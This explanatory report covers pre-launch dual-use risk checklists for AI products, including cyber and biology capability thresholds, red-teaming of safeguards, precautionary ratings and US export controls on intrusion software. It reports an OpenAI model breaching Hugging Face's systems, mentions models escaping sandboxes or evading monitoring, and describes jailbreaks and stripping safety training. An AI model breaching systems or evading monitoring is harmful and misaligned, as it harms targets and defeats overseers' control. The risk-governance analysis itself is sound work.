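# Dual-use risk checklists for AI products before launch

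## What a dual-use checklist is and what it should catch

A dual-use checklist is the set of questions, ratings, legal determinations and approvals that a developer completes before releasing an AI product. The developer uses it to decide whether to release the product as planned, restrict who can use it, change it, or withhold it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, recommends that a developer that cannot manage the risk adequately decide whether to modify or delay the deployment.

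Something is dual-use if people can use it both for legitimate purposes and to cause serious harm. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can help defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. Misuse is the deliberate use of a product to cause harm. NIST measures misuse risk by the probability and size of the harm, and leaves accidents to other guidance.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task because of the AI, compared with other available tools. The comparison matters. If a free scanner already finds the same flaw just as quickly, the AI product adds nothing, however alarming its output looks. The baseline is also a choice. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), compares help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so help that every rival model now gives still counts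 as uplift. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests, account checks and restricted access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. A checklist needs to rate risk both before and after safeguards, because safeguards can fail or disappear while the model's underlying ability remains. Under NIST's definitions, a model with dangerous abilities is still a dual-use model even if technical safeguards stop end users from reaching those abilities.

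### Weights, served models and products

Forms often use the word "model" for three different things. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that define its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a developer who publishes the weights has made an open-weight model, which others can reuse, modify or adapt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts a release as open once the weights are public, even if the training data stay private.

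A served model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API. The developer keeps the weights and can screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

A product built on someone else's model adds components to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose system. The added components can change what the product does without changing the model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) places system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and retrieval databases (documents the system looks up) outside the model, but notes that a system prompt can greatly influence the system's inferences.

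Two invented products illustrate the differences. Product B is a general model that a US company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trained with 3×10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit in which laws count training computation). The company sells access through an API. Product A is a security-testing agent, i.e. software that uses a model and tools to carry out a series of steps. It finds flaws in customers' code and shows whether an attacker could exploit them. Another US company, with $40 million in revenue, built it on B and fine-tuned it (trained it further on specialised data) with 3×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used to train B. Both companies sell in the US and the EU.

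A's maker cannot simply copy B's ratings into its own form. NIST warns that fine-tuning can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often, and A's tools may let it carry out an attack that B alone would only describe. B's test results are still a reasonable starting point. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models the relevant documentation within 14 days. If B's maker has signed, A's maker can ask for that documentation.

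If the developer later published B's weights, the account checks and request filters that protect the API would not protect downloaded copies. The residual-risk rating for the served model would no longer apply, and the developer would have few ways to take the weights back.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It does not cover AI systems, but developers should still assess the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. B's maker therefore has reason to think about agents like A before anyone builds one.

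### The parts of the checklist

A full checklist has seven parts, usually in this order.

| Part | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description and intended users | What is the product, and who will get it through which channel? | Model version, added tools and data, levels of access, customer groups, likely routes to misuse |
| Capability table | How far could the product help with each kind of misuse? | Tests of the product as sold, with a comparison to other available tools |
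| Safeguard evidence | How much of that help can an attacker still get? | Results of attempts to bypass the safeguards |
| Export classification | Does export law control the item, and does this sale need a licence? | Technical specification, destination, customer and end use, written reasoning |
| Government notification | Must the developer tell a government, or may it choose to? | Training compute, revenue, capability findings, planned dates |
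| Sign-off | Who accepted the residual risk? | Named approver, the evidence that person saw, any conditions |
| Events that reopen the review | What would make the answers out of date? | Written triggers, monitoring results, a person responsible for acting on them |

The description has to cover unwelcome users as well as intended ones. NIST recommends a threat profile for each likely misuse, covering who might misuse the model, for what task, how the model would help, and how harm would result. A's intended user is a security team that tests its own company's code. One threat profile would cover a criminal who uploads code that another company runs. The agent does the same work for both, so the description should include how A's maker checks that a customer has the right to test the code.

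The capability table lists areas of possible misuse and rates the product in each, often against a capability threshold. This is a written level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. A rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for enough scenarios to sample the main threats, varied methods and large enough groups of participants. It also calls for testers to have a version of the model that needs no jailbreak (a trick to get past refusals) and to be able to add the tools or fine-tuning that an attacker foreseeably could. For cyber abilities, it singles out tools, the addition that matters most for A.

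Someone must also combine the test results into a rating, and how they do so can determine the rating. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes an interface in which users choose how heavily a model's capability counts in its risk score. Changing that weight can substantially change the models' ratings and their order. A rating of "medium" is therefore nearly useless to a later reader on its own, so each row of the table should point to the tests behind the rating and the weight given to each.

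A checklist should cover how well the safeguards withstand attack as well as which ones the developer installed. NIST notes that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply once an adversary rephrases the request. Its draft recommends testing by a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, and recording the team's goal, expertise, access and time. If a team had only two days and no security experts, its failure to defeat the safeguards is weak evidence that they would stop a patient criminal group. The draft also suggests a margin of safety between the risk estimated before launch and the actual risk of the deployment, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

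Export classification determines where a product falls on a control list. In the US, each controlled item on the list has a code called an ECCN. I-Connect007, a trade publication, notes that the code alone doesn't determine how a company should handle every transaction. The company must also consider the customer and the end use, and be able to defend its reasoning. The maker of A could classify the agent once and still have to check a new foreign buyer next month.

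A developer should settle the checklist's questions about government notification well before the planned launch, because notification can delay it. Some notification is compulsory, depending on compute, revenue, capability or harm, and some is voluntary. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a US order of June 2026 under which developers may submit a model for evaluation. If the government designates the model a covered frontier model because of its cyber abilities, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

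Sign-off is recorded approval from a named person or body, and the release should not proceed without it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories of the EU code must judge whether the risks are acceptable before they decide to continue developing, sell or use the model. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), these include doing a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and starting that work only when leadership is satisfied. A signature with no record of what the signatory read would technically meet that condition but do very little to serve its purpose.

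Approval also becomes outdated. Samwald and colleagues have developers carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the market, and again under specified conditions. Developers must also reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident, weaker safeguards or a material change in what a model can do. For A, the most likely trigger is B's maker replacing B with a stronger version, which would change A's abilities even if A's maker did nothing.

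### Three traditions and no standard form

No common standard form contains all seven parts. NIST's draft comes close on misuse, with a list of documents for each recommended practice, but it is voluntary and its main text does not cover export classification. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after the consultation on the draft closed in March 2025. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

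The closest thing to a template is an example framework that METR (2025) placed in the public domain. It covers risk assessment, safeguards, testing standards, monitoring, reporting and the allocation of responsibility. However, METR calls its example frameworks "illustrative only" in *Published company policies*. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, similarly warns that the monitoring template in its *Appendix* is meant to show how decisions might work and does not propose particular thresholds.

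Developers therefore assemble the parts from three traditions, which grew up around different objects.

Export compliance deals with items and transactions. An EU recommendation for research organisations that handle dual-use items, published on EUR-Lex, covers risk assessment, top management commitment, red flags and controls on unlisted items. A dual-use checklist takes its classification, customer checks and much of its record-keeping from export compliance.

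In research review, one checklist for machine-learning papers includes a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Probe Before You Edit* (2026), on AI agents for drug design, answers "No" and explains that it discusses dual-use risks but documents no specific safeguards for release. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for the use of cybersecurity tools, answers "Yes" and refers the reader to an ethical statement. Either answer completes the form because the question concerns disclosure, and neither shows a reviewer whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

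Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies on capability thresholds, safeguards and release decisions, mainly for models. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found that all included safeguards at deployment and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and seven included a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. METR also stresses that each policy is unique, so the same rating from two companies may not mean the same thing.

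Some of the most likely gaps are between the traditions. A's maker might have the correct export code, and B's maker might have a careful framework, without anyone having tested the agent that customers buy.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit occurs when the checklist review leads the developer to restrict, change or withhold a product that would have given attackers serious uplift. A miss occurs when the developer releases such a product without adequate limits, even if the review rated its risk correctly. A false alarm occurs when the developer restricts, changes or delays a product that would have given attackers little beyond what they could get elsewhere.

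Suppose the review of A shows that anyone with a credit card can upload a stranger's code, and the maker adds an ownership check. That is a hit if the agent would otherwise have helped people who did this. If the maker instead relies on B's ratings and someone who breaks into company networks becomes a customer, the checklist has missed a risk. If the maker stops the agent from demonstrating exploits because of a high score on a written test, even though attackers can get the same help from free tools, customers lose a useful function with no gain in safety.

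These outcomes are hard to count. After a hit, there is no attack to prove the review was right, and outsiders see only a restriction, as they would after a false alarm. The number of delayed launches is therefore a poor measure of how well a checklist works.

NIST's draft suggests that developers start with cheap tests that can indicate a model lacks a dangerous ability, then move to more expensive and precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It acknowledges that realistic tests may fail to confirm a concern that a cheap test raised. Early false alarms are tolerable because later tests can correct them, but an early miss is worse because the model may never reach those tests. Misses are also more serious when the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't withdraw access afterward as it could with a served model.

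Several kinds of evidence help to show how often checklists succeed:

- Company frameworks, export rules and notification laws show which questions developers have promised, or have a duty, to answer.
- Records of real launches show who approved a release and whether a worrying rating changed it.
- Capability tests show what a model can do with the tools, time and instructions that the testers gave it.
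- Trials that compare people with and without AI help can measure uplift directly, for the tasks and participants in the trial.
- Records of misuse and incidents can expose misses, but only those that somebody detected and reported.
- Outside reviews can find gaps in written policies, as when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 31% for its risk modelling.
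- Studies of checklists in other fields can show whether completing a form changes what people do.

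## Capability tables in developers' written frameworks

To fill in a capability table, a developer needs a list of dangerous abilities and a description of each level of ability. Most published wording for these comes from the frontier safety frameworks of a few large companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually detailed definitions for cyberattacks, so the makers of Products A and B could reasonably start there.

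OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). An area qualifies only if it could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

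OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each risk area. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

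Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists its thresholds in a table of industry-wide recommendations for keeping catastrophic risks low. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and for automated research and development. These recommendations bind Anthropic less tightly than conditions on its own releases would. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified the AI research threshold without significantly changing the policy's substance.

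Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta have published comparable frameworks. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) adds harmful manipulation to the usual areas. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) sets one threshold in each area. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts from specific catastrophic outcomes and rates a model by how much it would contribute to one of them. Companies revise these texts often, so a developer that borrows wording should record the version and check for a newer one.

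| Framework | Areas covered | Levels | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | High: security controls in all three areas; safeguards against misuse before external release for biology and cyber; for cyber, also safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
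| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research and development | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for each other area | Heightened mitigations, recommended for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | One threshold for each kind of misuse | Security against theft of the weights; a reviewed safety case before general release |
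| Amazon, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | One threshold in each area | No deployment without adequate safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, High and Critical | Moderate: release with suitable safeguards. High: no release until safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate. Critical: stop development |

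(A misaligned model is one that pursues actions its developer did not intend. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.)

OpenAI and Meta use the word "High" for different things. OpenAI rates what the model can do, so a High model stays High after the company adds safeguards. Meta rates the risk that remains after safeguards, so they can bring a model down from High to Moderate. A product maker that receives a one-word rating from a supplier should find out whether it describes the model's capability or the remaining risk.

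The focus on severe harm makes these tables incomplete for smaller products. A criminal who used A to break into one retailer might do a few million dollars of damage, far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies, and in 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. A's maker would need to add a row for intrusions into single companies, the misuse it is most likely to see.

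OpenAI also lists research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical levels. One of these, long-range autonomy, is relevant to agents such as A. It covers a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, with nobody directing it.

### Revisions since August 2026

OpenAI's published framework lags behind its models. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber under the 2025 definitions.

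Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, after one of its models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promises that the framework will evolve to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 thresholds by then, so those remain the definitions to use.

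OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. A reviewer who copies an OpenAI rating should note which document it comes from, because the two serve different purposes.

### How the cyber thresholds differ

OpenAI rates a model High for cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model meets this threshold if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

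There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with tools to find flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and develop working zero-day exploits for them, without human intervention. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second way is for a model to invent and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

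The two levels differ in how well defended the targets are, how many of them the model can defeat, how new the attack is and how much direction a person must give. Automation alone does not separate them, because a High model may already run an attack from start to finish. Nor does the ability to develop zero-day exploits, since in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, High includes models that can develop working ones for use over a network.

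Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a small company's web server and exploits it after a person picks the target. The model is probably High if it can do this reliably for software that attackers care about, and it is close to Critical if it can do the same to several hardened browsers and operating systems with no help.

Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model at High once the safeguards are good enough, but at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Cyber is the only area where High triggers safeguards against the model itself as well as against its users. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or get around monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk.

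Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests by experts in which Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. The definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", but the published examples concern browsers and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that they were representative.

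Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. An earlier version, from February 2025, referred to cutting attackers' costs or resources by a factor of ten or more. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but testers can measure hours and dollars much more easily.

A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker (with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations) to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta lists outcomes, including the automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice.

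Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets no formal cyber threshold. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further investigation. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and can restrict a model on other grounds. But a developer who copied Anthropic's list of thresholds would have no cyber row, a serious omission for a product like A.

### Biology and chemistry

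For biology and chemistry, OpenAI separates the levels mainly by who receives the help. A High model gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. A Critical model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

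Anthropic divides its two thresholds similarly. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers significant help to more capable groups in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A model can cross CB-1 while remaining well short of CB-2. For example, troubleshooting a published procedure could help a beginner a lot without giving a specialist any new information.

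B is a general model, so its maker must complete this row in full. A's maker can rely largely on B's biology results, since it made A by fine-tuning B on security work. It should still check that the fine-tuning did not weaken B's refusals on biology.

### The choices behind a rating

Two careful reviewers can rate the same model differently if they start from different assumptions. The frameworks' definitions specify some of these assumptions, but testers have to choose others themselves.

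Developers can rate either a model's absolute ability or its uplift. OpenAI's definition of High for biology uses uplift, measured against a 2021 baseline. Its cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do, although High also depends on what currently limits attackers. A model might add little to what free tools already offer and still meet a definition based on ability alone. An uplift rating better estimates the harm a release would add, but an ability rating is easier to repeat the next year, when the free tools have changed.

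If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own model, but the capability rating stays the same. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

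The rating also depends on which attackers the review considers. Suppose A saves an expert two hours and lets a beginner do something they couldn't do before. Under Amazon's wording, the review would focus on a moderately skilled person. Considering only elite attackers would miss most of the people A could help, while a review limited to beginners could miss a skilled group that used A to attack hundreds of companies at once. A's maker should rate A for both kinds of attacker and use the higher rating.

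Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. OpenAI measures capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and use tools). If the company intends to release the weights, testing may need to include fine-tuning, because attackers could fine-tune the model too. The company then assesses the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk in a separate report.

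The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. Astra's ordinary score was 63%, but it rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. The higher score is a cautious upper estimate, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. The ordinary score doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that doesn't know the answer.

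### Precautionary ratings

When it is unclear from the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, a precautionary rating places the model at the higher level until better evidence is available.

OpenAI treated Astra as Critical before it had settled on that rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. It restricted network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights, extended monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This gave the company more than three weeks of added protection before it finished the assessment and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

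Astra's High rating for biology is still precautionary. The model scored above OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become so easy that they can't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three models in an earlier family as High for both cyber and biology, including the cheapest and fastest.

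OpenAI's wording reflects the difference, at least for Astra, which it says "reaches" Critical for cyber but which it is "treating" as High for biology. A checklist should preserve this difference because "High, demonstrated" and "High, not ruled out" may require the same safeguards at launch but should lead to different follow-up work. A precautionary rating needs a note of what evidence would lower it, or it can easily become permanent.

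Precaution can also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of it at launch, including defensive security work, which would be almost all of A's business. A precautionary High rating is still a sensible default for an agent that runs exploits, because A's maker can relax a restriction later more easily than it can undo a break-in. The rating is less sensible as a substitute for testing. If security experts could settle the question in two weeks, the maker should pay them to do it.

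### What NIST's draft adds

The NIST draft on misuse risk, AI 800-1, has no equivalent of the High or Critical levels. It leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable and focuses on the work related to that decision.

NIST's draft has seven objectives. Developers first anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, then make a plan for managing that risk and protect the model against theft. They measure the misuse risk and make sure they have managed it before deployment. After release, they collect and respond to evidence of misuse, and they are appropriately transparent about the risk. NIST lists practices under each objective, with recommendations for carrying them out.

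This order is useful for a company with no framework of its own. A's maker could write its threat profiles and choose its acceptable level of risk before looking at any test results. If it chose the level after seeing A's scores, it would be under strong pressure to choose one that A met.

NIST published the second draft in January 2025, adding appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. It also added material on open models and on the other companies that help bring a model to users. No final version seems to have followed, so developers should not claim that a product complies with a finished NIST standard.

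### The cyber row for Products A and B

Suppose both makers adopt OpenAI's definitions. B's maker tests B with refusals removed and gives it common security tools. B often finds exploitable flaws in ordinary business software, but the testers have to choose the targets and fix failed steps. It isn't clear whether B's help removes a bottleneck for attackers, so B's maker rates B High as a precaution.

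A's maker tests the complete agent, which is fine-tuned on security work and has a code analyser, a sandbox for trying exploits, and a record of its failed attempts. In most of the same programs, it goes from source code to a working exploit without help. This is automated discovery and exploitation, so A directly meets the definition of High. It occasionally finds flaws in hardened browsers and operating systems but doesn't turn them into working attacks.

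| Entry in the cyber row | Product B | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker tested | General model with refusals removed and common security tools | Complete agent with its own tools and fine-tuning |
| Assumed result | Finds and exploits flaws with regular human help | Finds and exploits flaws in ordinary business software without help |
| Capability level | High, as a precaution | High, demonstrated; Critical not reached on hardened targets |
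| Main safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and account checks | Proof that the customer may test the code, isolated test environment, activity logs |
| Main residual risk | A jailbreak restores help with exploits | A customer gives false proof and uploads another company's code |
| Reason to repeat the rating | New tools, a fine-tuning service or published weights | A new version of B, or permission for A to act on live networks |

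Both products are rated High, but the entries below the level are quite different. B's maker can train B to refuse requests for working exploits. A's maker can't do the same, because customers pay for A to produce them, so it has to rely much more on checking who the customer is and whose code they have uploaded. B's rating provides no evidence about how well those checks work.

In its two most recent generations of models, OpenAI gave its specialised security models the same cyber ratings as its general ones. It rated the general GPT-5.6 models High and Astra Critical. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company also rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in a programme for authorised security work, but a buyer comparing only the levels would see no difference between it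 and the general model.

OpenAI's rules on which releases need a review also support a separate rating for A. They cover agents that substantially extend what AI systems can do, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. Fine-tuned versions of a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. B is already at High, so this exemption would not apply to A. Even if B were below High, there would be good reason to expect an increase in A's abilities, because its maker fine-tuned it specifically to be better at finding and exploiting flaws.

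The small amount of computation used to fine-tune A would be a poor guide here, because most of A's advantage may come from tools that required no training.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further and argue that an evaluation of a base model does not transfer to versions that other people make from it. Their strongest evidence is work on open weights, in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. B's weights are not public, and B's maker can monitor and cut off A's access, so the argument applies less strongly to A. A's maker can still use B's results to decide which abilities to investigate first. Toh and Jain also suggest rating autonomy separately from ability, which would suit A because an agent that pauses for approval before each exploit is safer than one that works through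 a list of targets overnight, even if they use the same model.

A's maker may have trouble getting a version of B that does not refuse. It could ask B's maker to run the tests or provide supervised access. If neither is possible, it could count refusals as successes, as OpenAI does in its biology tests. This would probably overstate A's ability, but A's maker would know the direction of the error.

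### Does vague wording let a developer choose the answer?

OpenAI's cyber definitions contain several terms with no measure attached, including "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" and "many". The company that interprets these terms also benefits from a lower rating. To avoid a Critical rating, it could argue that four systems are not "many" or that a tester's brief hint was human intervention.

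Outside reviewers raised related concerns about the 2025 text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and criticises the safeguards sections for generally not stating how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the removal of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped readers compare models that were not yet High. OpenAI explained that those two levels had played no part in its decisions. That may be true, but outsiders lost a way to see when a model is approaching High.

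The developers' best reply is that exact cut-offs would also cause errors. OpenAI chooses warning scores before it tests a model, then makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound the tests were. Astra's biology results show why OpenAI might want that freedom. Astra scored below the warning score on one of the four tests, and two of the others may have been too easy. A rule that flagged a model only if it exceeded all four warning scores would have cleared Astra, while a rule that required only one would have flagged it, perhaps because of a test that was too easy. Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, saying that the thresholds it had set in advance turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected.

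This argument is a fair defence of using judgement, but a weaker one of leaving all the judgement to the developer, who also chooses the tests. OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests for Critical biology and adding three new ones, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds again. Replacing weak tests is good practice, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model stayed below Critical because of its capabilities or because of how the company measured them.

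OpenAI used its discretion to give Astra the stricter rating, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, that companies will always interpret vague words in their own favour. But this is only one case, and the evidence was strong enough that a lower rating would have been hard to defend. Models just below a threshold would be more revealing, but the public usually sees only the company's conclusion about them.

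The 2025 framework's wording on safeguards is even more open to interpretation than its wording on levels. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Readers can examine the safeguards OpenAI described, but they can't check that conclusion against the framework because it has no measure of "sufficiently".

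A's maker can remove much of this uncertainty from its own form before testing starts. It could name the 20 business programs that count as ordinary targets and the five browsers and operating systems that count as hardened. It could also decide how many attempts A gets, what help testers may give and how many successes would change the rating. To test the safeguards, it could hire people to submit code they have no right to test, after setting the number of accepted submissions that would stop the launch.

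## Export classification of AI products

US export law classifies a product mainly by its technical features and what its developer designed it to do, then considers who will receive it and why. A weak hacking tool can therefore be on the control list while a far more capable general model is not. Product A's High rating for cyber does not determine its export code, so its maker has to work through this part of the checklist separately, using the technical specification as well as the test results.

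The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters normally classify their own products and are liable for their mistakes. BIS often changes the classification entries, so exporters should record the date of the version they used.

### Is the item subject to the EAR?

An AI product's weights, source code, installable program and technical documents may each need their own classification. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items located in the US, US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from US technology. Products designed for military use may instead come under the State Department's arms regulations, so an exporter should first check whether those apply.

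Under Section 734.7, unclassified software and technology are generally not subject to the EAR once they are published, meaning anyone can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough. A developer that publishes weights for unrestricted reuse can rely on this exclusion. B's maker can't, because it sells only API access. A developer that shares weights only with approved researchers, or forbids recipients to redistribute the files, probably can't either.

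The rule for published source code is stricter for encryption software. Publishing the code usually removes it from the Export Administration Regulations, but if it uses non-standard cryptography, the developer must also notify the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency by email.

### The encryption entries

Nearly every commercial program encrypts something, so this step applies to many products that have nothing to do with secrecy. ECCN 5D002 covers software that uses strong cryptography to keep data confidential. For symmetric encryption, that means a key longer than 56 bits, and ordinary web connections use at least 128. A developer can't skip the entry just because the product's encryption comes from a standard library.

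Most such products still don't need an individual licence. Software that anyone can buy and install without much help often qualifies for the mass-market entry, 5D992, which has lighter controls. For much of the rest, exporters use Licence Exception ENC, a standing permission with conditions. For some products, including encryption products with "penetration capabilities" (the ability to attack or disrupt networks), ENC requires the exporter to send BIS a classification request first and, for many destinations, wait 30 days. A's maker should check whether this requirement applies to A.

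### Intrusion software and the exceptions for defenders

BIS added controls on hacking tools in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The controls rely on the defined term "intrusion software", which must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures such as sandboxing. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

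ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. ECCN 4E001 includes technology for developing intrusion software. Neither entry controls intrusion software itself, so a researcher who emails a malware sample to a colleague abroad is not exporting a 4D004 item, but a company that sells a program for producing such malware probably is.

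The phrase "specially designed or modified" is difficult to apply to AI products. A general-purpose model may be able to write exploits, but its maker designed it for general use, and the same abilities help it fix ordinary bugs. Suppose another company fine-tunes that model to exploit flaws and gives it a sandbox for testing its attacks. The resulting product probably meets the definition if its exploits get past protective countermeasures and run instructions supplied from outside. A product that only reports a suspicious line of code probably does not.

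The technology controls do not apply to two kinds of defensive work, vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. A's report to a customer about the customer's own code should qualify, but a report about code that the customer has no right to test would be much harder to defend.

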